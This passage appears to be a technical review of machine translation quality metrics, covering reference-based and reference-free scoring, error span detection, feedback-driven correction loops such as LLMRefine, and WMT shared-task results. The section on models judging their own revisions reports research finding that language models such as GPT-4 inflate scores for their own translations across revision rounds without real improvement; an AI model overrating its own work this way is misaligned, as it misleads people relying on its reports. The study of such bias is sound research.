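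It is also unclear how well SEScore2 would work on open-ended tasks such as story writing. The metric scores how close a text is to a reference, but two good stories written from the same prompt can have little in common.

### Later tests and newer metrics

In 2023 the developers entered a successor, SEScoreX, in WMT's metrics competition. Its training starts with SEScore2's synthetic data but also includes human ratings, and it uses a different base model, mT5-XL. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about SEScore2.

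*Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) combthed ten measures of agreement with human raters into one average. This average is on a different scale from Kendall correlation, since a metric that produced random scores from a system's name reached 0.529. SEScoreX scored 0.772 and came 12th of 32 metrics, in the same statistical group as BLEURT-20 (0.776) and COMET (0.779). BLEU scored 0.696, and XCOMET-Ensemble won with 0.825. The approach was still level with BLEURT and COMET two years after the systems in Xu and colleagues' main tests had competed, but larger metrics had overtaken all three.

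SEScoreX's results vary widely around the average. In Chinese to English, it had the fifth-highest Pearson correlation with human segment scores, at 0.536 against 0.378 for BLEURT-20. (Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.) At system level in the same language pair, its correlation was 0.797, below chrF's 0.809. On Hebrew-to-English segments, it ordered pairs less accurately than BERTScore.

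The reference caused part of the trouble in Chinese to English. Raters found more errors in the human reference than in the output of 11 of the 15 machine systems. When Freitag and colleagues built a new reference from the best-rated translation of each segment, every reference-based metric agreed better with the raters. SEScore2 is particularly vulnerable to errors in the reference because it never reads the source. If the reference contains a wrong date, SEScore2 penalizes a translation with the right date but not one that repeats the mistake. *REBEAL* (2026) tested metrics with deliberately corrupted references and found learned metrics more robust than those that compare surface wording. Swapping names in the reference even raised the average score for the surface metrics.

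A metric's rank also depends on how researchers measure its agreement with human raters. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applied five measures of agreement to Japanese-to-English data from WMT 2023, and one version of MetricX-23 ranked from 6th to 25th depending on the measure.

SEScore2's correlations are best read as specific to their period, because they were measured on output from systems that competed in 2020 to 2022. Newer metrics tend to use synthetic errors to supplement human ratings instead of replacing them. For example, MetricX-24 (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), which accepts the source, the reference or both, was trained first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of those and MQM ratings. To fill gaps in the ratings, both stages also included synthetic examples of known weaknesses, such as fluent translations unrelated to the source.

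### Why agreement does not make a metric safe to optimise

A metric's correlation with human ratings measures its average agreement with raters on translations from existing systems. Training pushes a system towards the translations that score highest, so a metric error that is too rare to affect the correlation much can still matter a great deal in training.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 translations, and the metric gives its highest score to a worthless one. That translation appears in 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.2%, so ordering all 999 wrongly lowers the metric's Kendall correlation by only 0.004. But a translation model that learns to produce this kind of output will receive the highest reward every time.

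A metric can agree well with human raters without checking a translation's meaning. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, a 2025 paper on how to evaluate metrics, includes results for a "sentinel" metric that is given only the translation, without the source or a reference. It ranked sixth by pairwise accuracy on one WMT 2024 test set. It can rank this high because awkward translations are often also inaccurate. It would be useless as a reward, since a fluent sentence about something else would score as well as a correct translation.

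Tests with unusual or deliberately difficult translations expose weaknesses that ordinary system output can hide. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2023) presents 36,476 examples, each pairing a good translation with one that contains a particular error. In one pair, the correct translation says that the air in a house was cooler than in an apartment "because the apartment had a broken air conditioner", while the incorrect one says "because the house had" one. No metric was best across all types of error, and reference-based metrics relied too much on wording shared with the reference. Another test set in WMT's 2023 evaluation contained translations of low and medium quality. Some metrics ranked the poor systems in reverse order, and some gave the same few scores to very different outputs.

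In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang (2023) searched for small word and character changes that would make BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET fail. In some cases, a metric rated the original and altered translations as very similar to each other but scored the altered one much lower against the reference. Huang did the study partly because metrics might be used in training.

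These tests did not include SEScore2, but it could fail in similar ways because its synthetic training data has no examples of a model repeating a phrase endlessly or returning an empty line.

Results from WMT 2022 allow a more direct comparison between a metric's agreement with raters and its usefulness as a target. Freitag and colleagues sampled 256 candidate translations per sentence from one model, used BLEU and COMET separately to select the candidate most similar to the rest, and had people rate the selections. BLEU ranked last of the 13 reference-based metrics in agreement with raters, and the version of COMET used for selection was among the best. Yet BLEU's selections received fewer penalty points per segment for errors in English to German (0.96 against 1.08) and English to Russian (1.85 against 2.10). COMET's were slightly better for Chinese to English (2.87 against 3.00). The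 differences are small, but COMET's much closer agreement with raters did not reliably lead to better translations, even when the choice was limited to 256 candidates.

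## Metrics that need no reference and metrics that locate errors

SEScore2 needs references, so it cannot supply rewards for text that nobody has translated. Most text has never been translated, and a developer may have millions of such web pages or user requests.

When references are missing, another translation system can write them. Ito and colleagues call these pseudo-references and note that the metric then depends heavily on their quality. Using such a score as a reward would also pull the model towards the other system's wording, including its mistakes. A reference-free metric avoids this by comparing the translation with the source. Because it needs no reference, it is also useful for picking the best of several candidates and for removing bad translations from training data.

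### What a metric loses without a reference

A reference-free metric has to match meaning across languages instead of comparing two texts in the same language. Ito and colleagues review several simple ways of doing this, all of which have weaknesses. A program can compare the embeddings of the source and the translation, but some multilingual models place a sentence far from its translation. It can translate the output back into the source language, but then the score also reflects errors in the second translation. It can check that the same names and key terms occur on both sides, but this misses an added "not".

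Most reference-free metrics learn to compare the source with the translation from examples, usually human ratings. Where ratings are lacking, developers can use a reference-based metric to score translations that have references, then train a second metric to predict those scores from the source and translation alone. SEScore2 could provide the scores, though the second metric would probably also learn SEScore2's mistakes.

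A learned metric can use any feature of its training data that predicts the ratings, even one that does not make a translation good. Researchers call the link between such a feature and the ratings a spurious correlation. One example is the link between fluency and accuracy, which let the translation-only "sentinel" metric rank high on WMT 2024 data. In 2022 Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto found evidence that reference-free metrics for summaries and dialogue relied on such cues, including length, word overlap and the predictability of the text.

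The WMT 2025 evaluation gives an idea of how far such cues can go in translation. Lavie and colleagues included a sentinel of this kind and another that gets only the source. The evaluation averaged two measures of agreement with human raters:

- At system level, soft pairwise accuracy is high if the metric prefers the same systems as the raters, with similar statistical certainty.
- At segment level, the measure is the share of pairs of translations of the same source that the metric and the raters order alike, with an adjustment for ties.

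The translation-only sentinel averaged 0.533 over the 14 language pairs with references. CometKiwi-22, which gets both the source and the translation, averaged 0.505. The sentinel also scored higher on the two pairs without references, 0.542 to 0.501.

This does not prove that CometKiwi-22 ignores the source. The sentinel was trained on WMT data up to 2022, while CometKiwi-22's WMT ratings end in 2019, and the long, difficult test segments were unlike the training data of both. But access to the source gave CometKiwi-22 no visible advantage here. Its system-level score was only 0.526, compared with 0.509 for the source-only sentinel, which gives every translation of a sentence the same score and so cannot tell systems apart. When Lavie and colleagues removed translation systems that might have been tuned on metrics, CometKiwi-22's score rose only to 0.551.

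Metrics may also respond to cues other than fluency. According to Lavie and colleagues, trained metrics tend to follow the average quality of each language in their data, so they are likely to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages. Ito and colleagues report that language models used as judges tend to rate longer texts higher. A translation model trained on a metric with that bias could raise its reward by adding words.

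### Metrics that return only a score

CometKiwi-22 processes the source and the translation together in InfoXLM, a pretrained multilingual language model, so it can relate a word in one text directly to words in the other. SEScore2 processes its two sentences separately and compares only their averaged representations. CometKiwi-22 was trained on direct assessments collected at WMT from 2017 to 2019 and on MLQE-PE, a collection of rated translations. It outputs a single number, and training reduces the squared difference between that number and the human rating.

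MetricX, a family of metrics from Google, uses the same design with and without references. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built the successor to MetricX-24 by adapting Gemma 3, an open-weights language model. They trained the 12-billion-parameter version in the same two stages as MetricX-24. The metric had to predict both direct assessment and MQM scores in the 2025 evaluation, so a label in the input shows which type of score an example carries.

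MetricX-24's training data addresses spurious cues with synthetic examples, including fluent but unrelated translations and translations that leave out part of the source. With these examples in the data, fluency alone no longer predicts a good rating. However, they protect only against failures that the developers thought to include.

### Metrics that mark or describe errors

A metric that locates errors needs more detailed training data or a model that can already follow instructions. The main designs differ in their training data and output.

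| Metric | Training data | Training objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-22 | Human ratings | Predict the rating | Score |
| MetricX-25 | Human ratings | Predict the rating | Score |
| xCOMET | Human ratings and marked errors | Predict the rating and label each token | Score and error spans |
| GemSpanEval | MQM annotations | Reproduce the annotation | Error spans with severity and category |
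| Prompted language model | None specific to the task | None | Usually a list of errors |
| InstructScore | Synthetic errors with explanations | Reproduce the report | Written report and score |
| Remedy-R | Pairs of translations with a preference | Reinforcement learning from the preferences | Written analysis and score |

xCOMET extends the COMET design. It predicts a score for the whole translation and also decides for each token whether it belongs to an error and how severe that error is. The training loss has two parts, one for the score and one for the token labels. The two versions that Lavie and colleagues tested have 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters, and both can work with the source, the reference or both.

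Generative metrics write out the errors as text instead of labelling tokens. GemSpanEval is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that Juraska and colleagues fine-tuned on MQM annotations from WMT 2020 to 2024. It returns a structured list that quotes each error. A word such as "the" may occur four times in a paragraph and be wrong only once, so the model learned to add neighbouring words until the quoted text is unique.

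Other systems copy the translation and put tags around the errors. AIP, another entry in the 2025 evaluation, uses numbered tags with OpenAI's reasoning models and marks omissions with an empty tag where the text is missing. Omissions are awkward to mark in the other formats because there is no wrong word to label or quote. Cohere's model, described in *North Small Translate*, also writes tags, which always contain a severity and can include an error category.

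A metric needs training data that labels error types to learn to name them. WMT's 2026 annotations record only the location and severity of each error, with 49.1% major and 50.9% minor according to *In the Blind*. A metric trained on them would need other data to distinguish a mistranslation from a grammatical error.

Large language models can also annotate errors without training for the task. GEMBA-MQM gives the model instructions, and in some versions a few worked examples, and asks it to list errors in the MQM style. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a system that prompts GPT-4.1 mini in three passes and merges the results into one list. The system derives the error spans and the score from this list, and judges the segment free of errors if the list is empty.

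A prompted model can give a useful score without listing errors. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried six main prompting strategies and kept those that best separated good translations from bad ones. Among prompts with similar results, they chose the cheapest, which asks only for a score. A score alone suits a developer who wants to filter translations, but it doesn't show a corrector which errors to fix.

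InstructScore, from several of SEScore2's developers, writes a report on the errors in a translation. GPT-4 wrote its training examples, each of which contains a sentence with errors, the location, type and severity of each error, and an explanation of each. A smaller language model learned from these examples to write such a report when given a reference and a translation, and the severities add up to a score. Scoring requires a reference, but not human ratings or GPT-4.

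*Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written examples with 60,000 pairs of translations, each labelled to show which translation was better, from two language pairs. The model writes a step-by-step analysis of accuracy, fluency and completeness, and then a final score. Reinforcement learning trains it to agree with the labels, without marked errors or reports copied from a larger model. It was competitive with leading metrics on WMT data from 2022 to 2024 and also worked on languages outside its training set.

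Remedy-R could pick the better translation even if its analysis named an error that does not exist, and preferences would not reveal the mistake. Tan and colleagues checked the analyses with GPT-4 and used them to revise translations. The revisions improved the output of several models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which suggests that the analyses contain useful information about the errors.

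### One mistranslation, three kinds of output

*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows the practical difference between these outputs. The English source is "I've wanted to fly since I was a child," and the German translation is "Ich wollte fliegen, da ich ein Kind war." English "since" can refer to time or to a reason. The translation uses "da" ("because"), where the reference has "seit", which refers to time. The German sentence is fluent but says that the speaker wanted to fly because they were a child.

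The outputs below are invented, and all three treat "da" as one major error.

| Output | Content | For a corrector | For a trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −5 | Shows that something is wrong | One reward for the whole sentence |
| List of spans | "da": major | Shows which word to change | A penalty for that word alone |
| Written report | "Da" gives a reason, but the source refers to time. Use "seit". | Shows the problem and a possible solution | A score, if the report includes severities |

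A score of −5 could also mean five minor errors, so a corrector with only the number may change words that were right. The list is enough for a person or model proficient in both languages. The explanation helps most when the mistake is hard to see, as it is here, because "da" is a correct translation of "since" in other sentences. LLMRefine, a method for correcting translations, therefore uses a model that reports errors instead of just a score.

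A single score is the simplest training signal to use, but an error lowers the reward for the correct words as well as the wrong one. Over many examples, the model can still learn to avoid "da" in such sentences because translations with "seit" score higher. Error spans could make this learning more direct by placing the penalty on the error, but if the metric marks "Kind" (child) by mistake, the penalty falls on a correct word.

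Lyu and colleagues found such a mistake when they prompted Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to mark the errors in this sentence. The model's most probable annotation was wrong. It had a log-probability of −2.86, compared with −10.84 for the human annotation, so the model assigned it nearly 3,000 times the probability of the human one.

Lyu and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model generate up to 256 annotations and choosing the one most similar, on average, to the others, instead of the most probable one. This significantly improved the marking of errors in translations from WMT 2024. Generating hundreds of annotations for each translation takes a lot of computation, so they also trained a model to produce the chosen annotation directly.

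### How much a reference still helps

Lavie and colleagues' report on WMT 2025 says in its subtitle that "references still help". The clearest evidence comes from metrics that have versions both with and without references. The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs that have references.

| Metric | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.698 |
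| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.666 |
| MetricX-25 | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 | 0.633 |
| MetricX-25 | No | 0.681 | 0.524 | 0.602 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.624 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.505 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.672 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | No | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.669 |

TASER prompts OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. Adding a reference raised TASER's average by 0.032 and MetricX-25's by 0.031. The gap between COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 is much larger, but these two metrics also use different base models.

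The choice of metric mattered more than whether it used a reference. GEMBA-v2, which uses no reference, had the same average score as chrF and a higher one than COMET-22, both of which use references. GPT-4.1 had the highest system-level score, but its segment-level score was slightly below the 0.494 of the sentinel metric that sees only the translation. GPT-4.1 is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to supplying rewards.

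Poor references hurt the metrics that relied on them, as they had in 2023. Human raters ranked the reference alone at the top in five language pairs, but only in the middle for English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. In the pairs with poor references, the system-level scores of BLEU, chrF and three similar metrics were about 0.14 to 0.16 lower. COMET-22's score was only 0.043 lower, and several reference-free language models scored 0.11 to 0.20 higher. Because the comparison is between different language pairs, reference quality may not explain the entire difference.

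Some translations in the test were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For English to Serbian, for example, some systems used the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics identified translations that a human had scored below 10 out of 100, using the best threshold for each metric. On the Serbian data, a second human rater reached an F1 score of 86%, Claude 4 reached 73%, CometKiwi-22 55% and GEMBA-v2 29%. A metric that does well on average can therefore still miss some of the worst translations. Identifying them would be harder in real use, because the best threshold is not known in advance.

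By 2026 the strongest metrics in WMT's evaluation no longer needed a reference. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces the official results for eight priority translation directions:

| Metric | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | No | 0.924 | 0.736 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | No | 0.920 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
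| chrF | Yes | 0.890 | 0.601 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.862 | 0.610 | 0.736 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.822 | 0.540 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.724 | 0.426 | 0.575 |

The higher numbers are not comparable with those from 2025 because the languages, the segment-level measure and the references all changed. The segment-level measure is now a correlation between score differences instead of the share of correctly ordered pairs. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, whereas WMT planned to create the 2026 references by editing machine translations or by generating and selecting synthetic ones. The results therefore do not show how the prompted models would compare with metrics that had excellent human references.

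CometKiwi-22 also uses no reference, but it came far behind the prompted models in both years, so the lack of a reference does not explain the newer metrics' accuracy. Model size and general language ability probably account for much of the gap. GEMBA-poly, which prompts the older Llama 3.3 70B without a reference, averaged only 0.697.

Prompted judges are also more consistent than people, but consistent scores can still be wrong. The Hunyuan team compared ten annotators with its own metric, TransRubric, which lists errors by type and severity and then gives a score from 0 to 100. The test used 651 translations between Chinese and English. When TransRubric scored the same translation ten times, its scores had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 across the ten annotators. On pairs of translations, it agreed with an expert-corrected standard 59.9% of the time, compared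 with an average of 54.7% for the annotators.

Cost remains a reason to use smaller metrics as rewards. Garland and Berger needed 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens to score the WMT 2026 test data with GPT-5.4, even with a short prompt and up to 20 segments per request. Training would require scoring several candidates for each source sentence, often over many rounds. A small trained metric outputs a score without generating text and can run on the developer's own hardware.

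### How accurately metrics locate errors

Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder than ranking translations. In the 2025 evaluation, Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's error spans with those of a human rater, character by character. Precision is the share of characters marked by the metric that the rater also marked, recall is the share of characters marked by the rater that the metric also marked, and F1 combines the two into one number. A correctly located error with the wrong severity received half credit.

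| Source of the error spans | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 averaged by segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 47.0% | 48.3% | 47.5% | 71.6% |
| GemSpanEval | 27.7% | 10.9% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 21.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 16.1% |
| AIP | 9.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% | 30.3% |
| AutoLQA | 15.6% | 9.7% | 9.1% | 15.9% |

The metrics' figures are averages over 16 language pairs, and the second human rater's figures cover the 14 pairs that had one. AutoLQA is a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. xCOMET-XXL had access to references in this test, so having references did not solve the problem.

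GemSpanEval marked relatively little and missed about nine-tenths of what the human rater had marked. AIP found twice as much of it but had much lower precision, although its prompt told the model to mark only errors it was confident about. A corrector that used AIP's spans would be asked to change many words the rater had not marked.

AIP does much better when every segment counts equally, regardless of how many characters the rater marked in it. In English to Egyptian Arabic, raters often marked entire segments because the translation was in the wrong dialect, and those segments dominate when characters are counted instead. Lyu and colleagues point out that averaging by segment also has a flaw under the usual F1 calculation. If the human marked nothing, a metric that marks one minor error scores zero, the same as if it had marked the entire translation. They propose a softer version of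 F1 that accounts for the amount and severity of the marking.

The large gap between metrics and humans also depends on the language pair. For English to Maasai, where raters often marked the entire segment, the second human reached an F1 of 93.4%. For English to Japanese, the second human reached 12.0% and AIP 10.1%, and for English to Chinese, 12.3% and 8.9%. Where errors are short and debatable, a metric could hardly score much higher, because the human raters rarely marked the same characters.

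Raters also miss errors, as the comparison of WMT's raters with highly skilled professionals showed, so some spans that count as false alarms in this test are probably real mistakes. A low F1 is good evidence that a metric and a rater disagree about where the errors are, but weaker evidence about how often the metric's corrections would be wrong.

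## Correcting a translation with a metric's feedback

A metric that marks errors can help improve a translation without any training. A program translates the source text, runs the metric on the result, and asks a language model to fix the marked errors. It then scores the revision, and can repeat the cycle until the metric finds no more errors or a set number of rounds has passed. No model's weights change, so these corrections don't improve later translations, and each new sentence has to go through the same process.

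Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *LLMRefine*, worked out this loop in detail. Wenda Xu, the lead author, also led the work on SEScore2.

### How LLMRefine works

PaLM 2, a Google language model, writes the first translation and the revisions. To supply the feedback, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of PaLM 2 on MQM annotations, using 17,185 examples for Chinese to English and 35,340 for English to German. This error model takes the source and the translation and, like InstructScore, writes out the location, type and severity of each error. The listed errors also determine a score on the simplified MQM scale. SEScore2 could not supply this feedback, because it needs a reference and returns only a score.

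In one example, a Chinese sentence says that someone waited an hour and a half for a meal. PaLM 2 translated it as "A meal had been waiting for an hour and a half." The error model marked "A meal had been waiting" as a major mistranslation, with a score of −5. The program then included this finding in the prompt for the revision.

A revision can be worse than the text it replaces, so the program needs a rule for keeping or discarding it. Xu and colleagues compared three:

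- **Always accept** keeps every revision.
- **Greedy uphill** keeps a revision only if the error model gives it a better score.
- **Simulated annealing** keeps every revision that scores at least as well, and sometimes keeps a worse one.

Under simulated annealing, the probability of keeping a revision is

p = min(1, exp((new score − old score) / (nT))).

T is a temperature that starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round, and n is a constant that sets how much a drop in score matters. Xu and colleagues tried values of n from 1 to 10 on older test data and chose 4. In round one, nT is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so a revision that scores one point worse is accepted with probability exp(−1/3.2), or about 0.73. By round ten, T has fallen to about 0.31 and that probability to 0.45.

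| Revision compared with the current text | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score or better | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 point worse (one more minor error) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 5 points worse (one more major error) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The early rounds explore different wordings, partly because the temperature also controls how varied the revisions are. In later rounds, the program almost never accepts a revision that adds a major error, but it still accepts one that adds a minor error nearly half the time. It returns the text it has after the last round, though an earlier version may have been better.

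The meal sentence shows why greedy uphill can fail. Greedy uphill kept the original wording for five rounds because no revision scored better than −5. Under simulated annealing, several rewordings also scored −5, but the search could move on because simulated annealing always accepts a candidate with an equal score. The fifth candidate, "A meal took an hour and a half to arrive", scored 0. An earlier candidate contained PaLM 2's comments on the mistake as well as a translation. It also scored −5, so the error model evidently did not penalize the comments.

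### What the loop gained

The paper's summary reports an improvement of up to 1.7 points on MetricX, which in this test used reference translations and gave higher scores to better output. The gain depends on which sentences are included in the average. In the WMT 2022 data, the error model flagged 407 of 1,875 Chinese-to-English translations and 465 of 2,037 English-to-German ones, and the program left the rest unchanged. One round of revision raised the average over whole test sets by 0.4 to 1.0 points. On the flagged sentences alone, the gain was 1.6 to 2.7 points, as the last row of this table shows.

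| Feedback in the prompt | Chinese–English 2022 | English–German 2022 | Chinese–English 2023 | English–German 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 66.1 | 77.0 | 65.7 | 75.1 |
| Request to improve, no feedback | 67.7 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Score only | 67.5 | 77.2 | 67.2 | 76.3 |
| Statement that there are errors | 67.6 | 77.9 | 67.3 | 76.5 |
| Full list of errors | 68.8 | 78.6 | 68.2 | 76.9 |

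The full list was the best feedback on every test set, but for Chinese to English, a bare request to improve the translation gave more than half of the gain. Applying the same request to every sentence in the 2022 English-to-German test set lowered the average score from 83.1 to 78.9. The flagged sentences hardly changed, so the damage must have come from the 1,572 sentences where the error model had found no errors. Much of the error model's value was in keeping PaLM 2 from rewriting good translations.

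More rounds helped further. After five rounds, simulated annealing had the highest MetricX score on all four sets of flagged sentences, 0.2 to 0.9 points above the next best rule.

MetricX and the error model both learned from human ratings of WMT translations, so they may share some mistakes. The human test is therefore stronger evidence. Professional bilingual raters compared pairs of translations for the 465 flagged English-to-German sentences, with one rater per pair. They preferred the translation revised by one round of LLMRefine in 38% of cases and the original in 16%, and saw no difference in 46%. After five rounds, they preferred the simulated annealing version in 31% of cases and the greedy uphill version in 22%.

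### Missed errors and false alarms

These gains came from an error model that often disagreed with human raters about where the errors were. Its character-level F1 score on WMT 2022 news was 0.24 for English to German and 0.30 for Chinese to English. For English to German, the human rater had also marked 28% of the characters the model marked (its precision), and the model found 21% of the characters the rater had marked (its recall).

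An inexact mark can still be useful because the language model receives the entire sentence and may repair an error slightly outside the marked words. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving PaLM 2 the spans marked by human raters instead of the error model's list. The resulting translations scored only 0.2 to 0.3 MetricX points higher.

A correction can fail because the error model misses an error or marks a correct word as wrong. Suppose the source means "We don't speak Italian" and the translation is "We don't speak Spanish". If the error model misses the wrong language, it returns a score of 0 and the loop ends with the mistake in place. If it instead marks "speak" as a major error, the language model may write "We don't know Spanish", which could score 0 and replace the original. The score would then rise by five points even though the only change was to a correct word. None of the three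 acceptance rules can prevent this, because they all rely on the same error model to list the errors.

False alarms matter more when the translation is already good. *Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (2022) makes this argument for professional translations, and gives precision more weight than recall because most of the text is right. On one of its test sets, a fine-tuned translation model made 31.4% of the human revisers' edits, but only 3.3% of its own edits matched theirs. A post-editing model, which corrects finished translations, made just 7.3% of the revisers' edits, but 51.2% of its own matched theirs, so it left more errors in place while doing far less damage.

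Some newer systems add a check against needless changes. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) has one step that lists errors in the MQM style and another that repairs them. A verification prompt then labels each listed error as resolved, partly resolved or unresolved, and tells the model not to make changes for any other reason. This limits new errors, but it cannot correct an error that the first step missed.

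### Models that judge their own revisions

The loop is simplest when one language model translates, lists the errors, revises and scores the result. The danger is that the model overrates its own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, call this self-bias and measure it as the average difference between the model's score and the true one:

bias = (1/n) · Σ (model's score − true score).

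A positive value means the model scores its output too high. They also measured how skewed the differences were, since a few large overestimates and many small underestimates can average to zero.

The translation test covered Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, with 100 sentences per language. Six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA 2, revised their translations for ten rounds and kept a revision only if the MQM-style score they gave it was higher than before. BLEURT, converted to the MQM scale, stood in for the true score. All six models showed self-bias, which grew over the rounds. The scores GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations rose steadily, while the BLEURT scores stayed about the same.

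Xu and colleagues checked this with a human rater, who marked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each of three models before and after the ten rounds. The rater found no measurable improvement in any of the models.

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 had replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated", but it still described the rats as having diabetes. The human rater again gave the translation −11, while GPT-4 gave it 0.

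The acceptance rule helps explain the growth. Even if a revision leaves the quality unchanged, the model's score may rise or fall by chance. The rule keeps the rises and discards the falls, so the score climbs without any improvement. A separate error model does not remove this effect, so the number of errors fixed according to LLMRefine's error model is weaker evidence than the human comparison.

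Xu and colleagues found less bias in larger models and in loops with accurate outside feedback. Revision also made the text more fluent and easier to understand, even where it did not fix the errors it targeted. The models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are weak evidence of how strong the bias is in current ones.

### The WMT 2025 correction task

The 2025 evaluation at WMT included a contest in correcting translations with as few changes as possible. The data consisted of 6,000 translations from English, with 1,000 each into Chinese, Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian. Each came with a quality score and marked errors. The ranking depended on the gain in quality, measured by CometKiwi-22:

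ΔCOMET = COMET(source, corrected translation) − COMET(source, original translation).

A second measure, the gain-to-edit ratio, is this gain divided by the Translation Edit Rate (TER) between the original and the correction. TER is the number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts needed to turn one text into the other, relative to text length. A gain of 0.02 from changing a tenth of the words gives a ratio of 0.2, while the same gain from changing half of them gives 0.04.

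WMT (2025) planned to include a program that makes no edits among its baselines. This program scores exactly 0 on ΔCOMET, which proved hard to beat.

| System | Method | ΔCOMET | Gain-to-edit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1 | Retranslate, then choose by CometKiwi-22 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| Phrase-S1 | Improve fluency, with reasoning steps | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Baseline | Correct the errors marked by xCOMET | 0.000 | −0.001 |
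| Baseline | Retranslate from scratch | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Pacifico | Explain the errors, then correct them | −0.006 | −0.033 |
| Phrase-S3 | Correct errors only | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Phrase-S2 | Improve fluency | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Replace the marked words | −0.011 | −0.007 |

Four of the six submissions scored worse than no correction at all. The three Phrase systems did not even use the error information supplied.

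The winner's first place is less impressive than it looks because the system chose its translations with CometKiwi-22, the metric that also determined the contest ranking. Up to six language models translated each source text from scratch, and the system kept whichever version scored highest (Padmanabhan, 2025, *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?*). It kept the original translation in 2,829 cases. Because the original was always a candidate, no segment's score could fall. Padmanabhan calls the method impractical because it requires too much computation and notes that nobody had checked the gains with human raters.

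Lavie and colleagues also compared the corrections with references. The winner's corrections raised BLEURT by 0.010 but lowered chrF by 0.577 points, while retranslating from scratch raised BLEURT by 0.003 and chrF by 3.670 points. The winner's corrections therefore brought the translations slightly closer to the references in meaning, as BLEURT measures it, but not in wording.

Padmanabhan's other entry, SurreyPAI-S2, is closer to targeted repair. It replaced marked words with blanks and had a 9-billion-parameter language model fill them in. Translations with a quality score of 0.90 or more were left unchanged. For those between 0.50 and 0.90, the program blanked out only the more serious errors, if there were any. The method often made translations worse, and some outputs contained leftover text from the prompt. Many of the original translations came from larger models than the one repairing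 them, which probably contributed to the poor result.

The original translations were already good, which affected every system. Lavie and colleagues describe a recurring pattern. Neural correctors could improve the output of older statistical systems but at first had trouble with neural translations. By 2024, correctors based on large language models could improve neural translations, but in 2025 they had trouble with text from other large language models. The largest gains in the 2025 task were in Icelandic, which fits earlier findings that weaker translations leave more to correct.

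An average gain-to-edit ratio can also hide a few very bad corrections. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) calculated the ratio for each sentence its system changed. In one setting, the median was positive (0.0048) but the mean was negative (−0.0019), because the system heavily rewrote a minority of sentences with little or no benefit.

WMT no longer listed a correction task for 2026. In a new task, systems had to identify segments with no errors, which a publisher could use without human review. A correction system must also recognize error-free sentences so that it can leave them alone.

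### Error highlights for professional editors

A human editor can ignore a false alarm, so error marks might be more useful to people than to a language model. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Of these, 24 edited machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts in the main experiment. The others prepared one of the sets of highlights or rated the results. Each editor worked under one of four conditions:

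- no highlights
- highlights from xCOMET
- highlights where the translation model itself had been uncertain
- highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed

No type of highlight made editors consistently faster. Speed depended more on the individual editor and the type of text. Two-thirds of the editors given highlights were up to twice as slow on biomedical texts as they had been without them, and the same share were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that editors stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can fix problems of style quickly.

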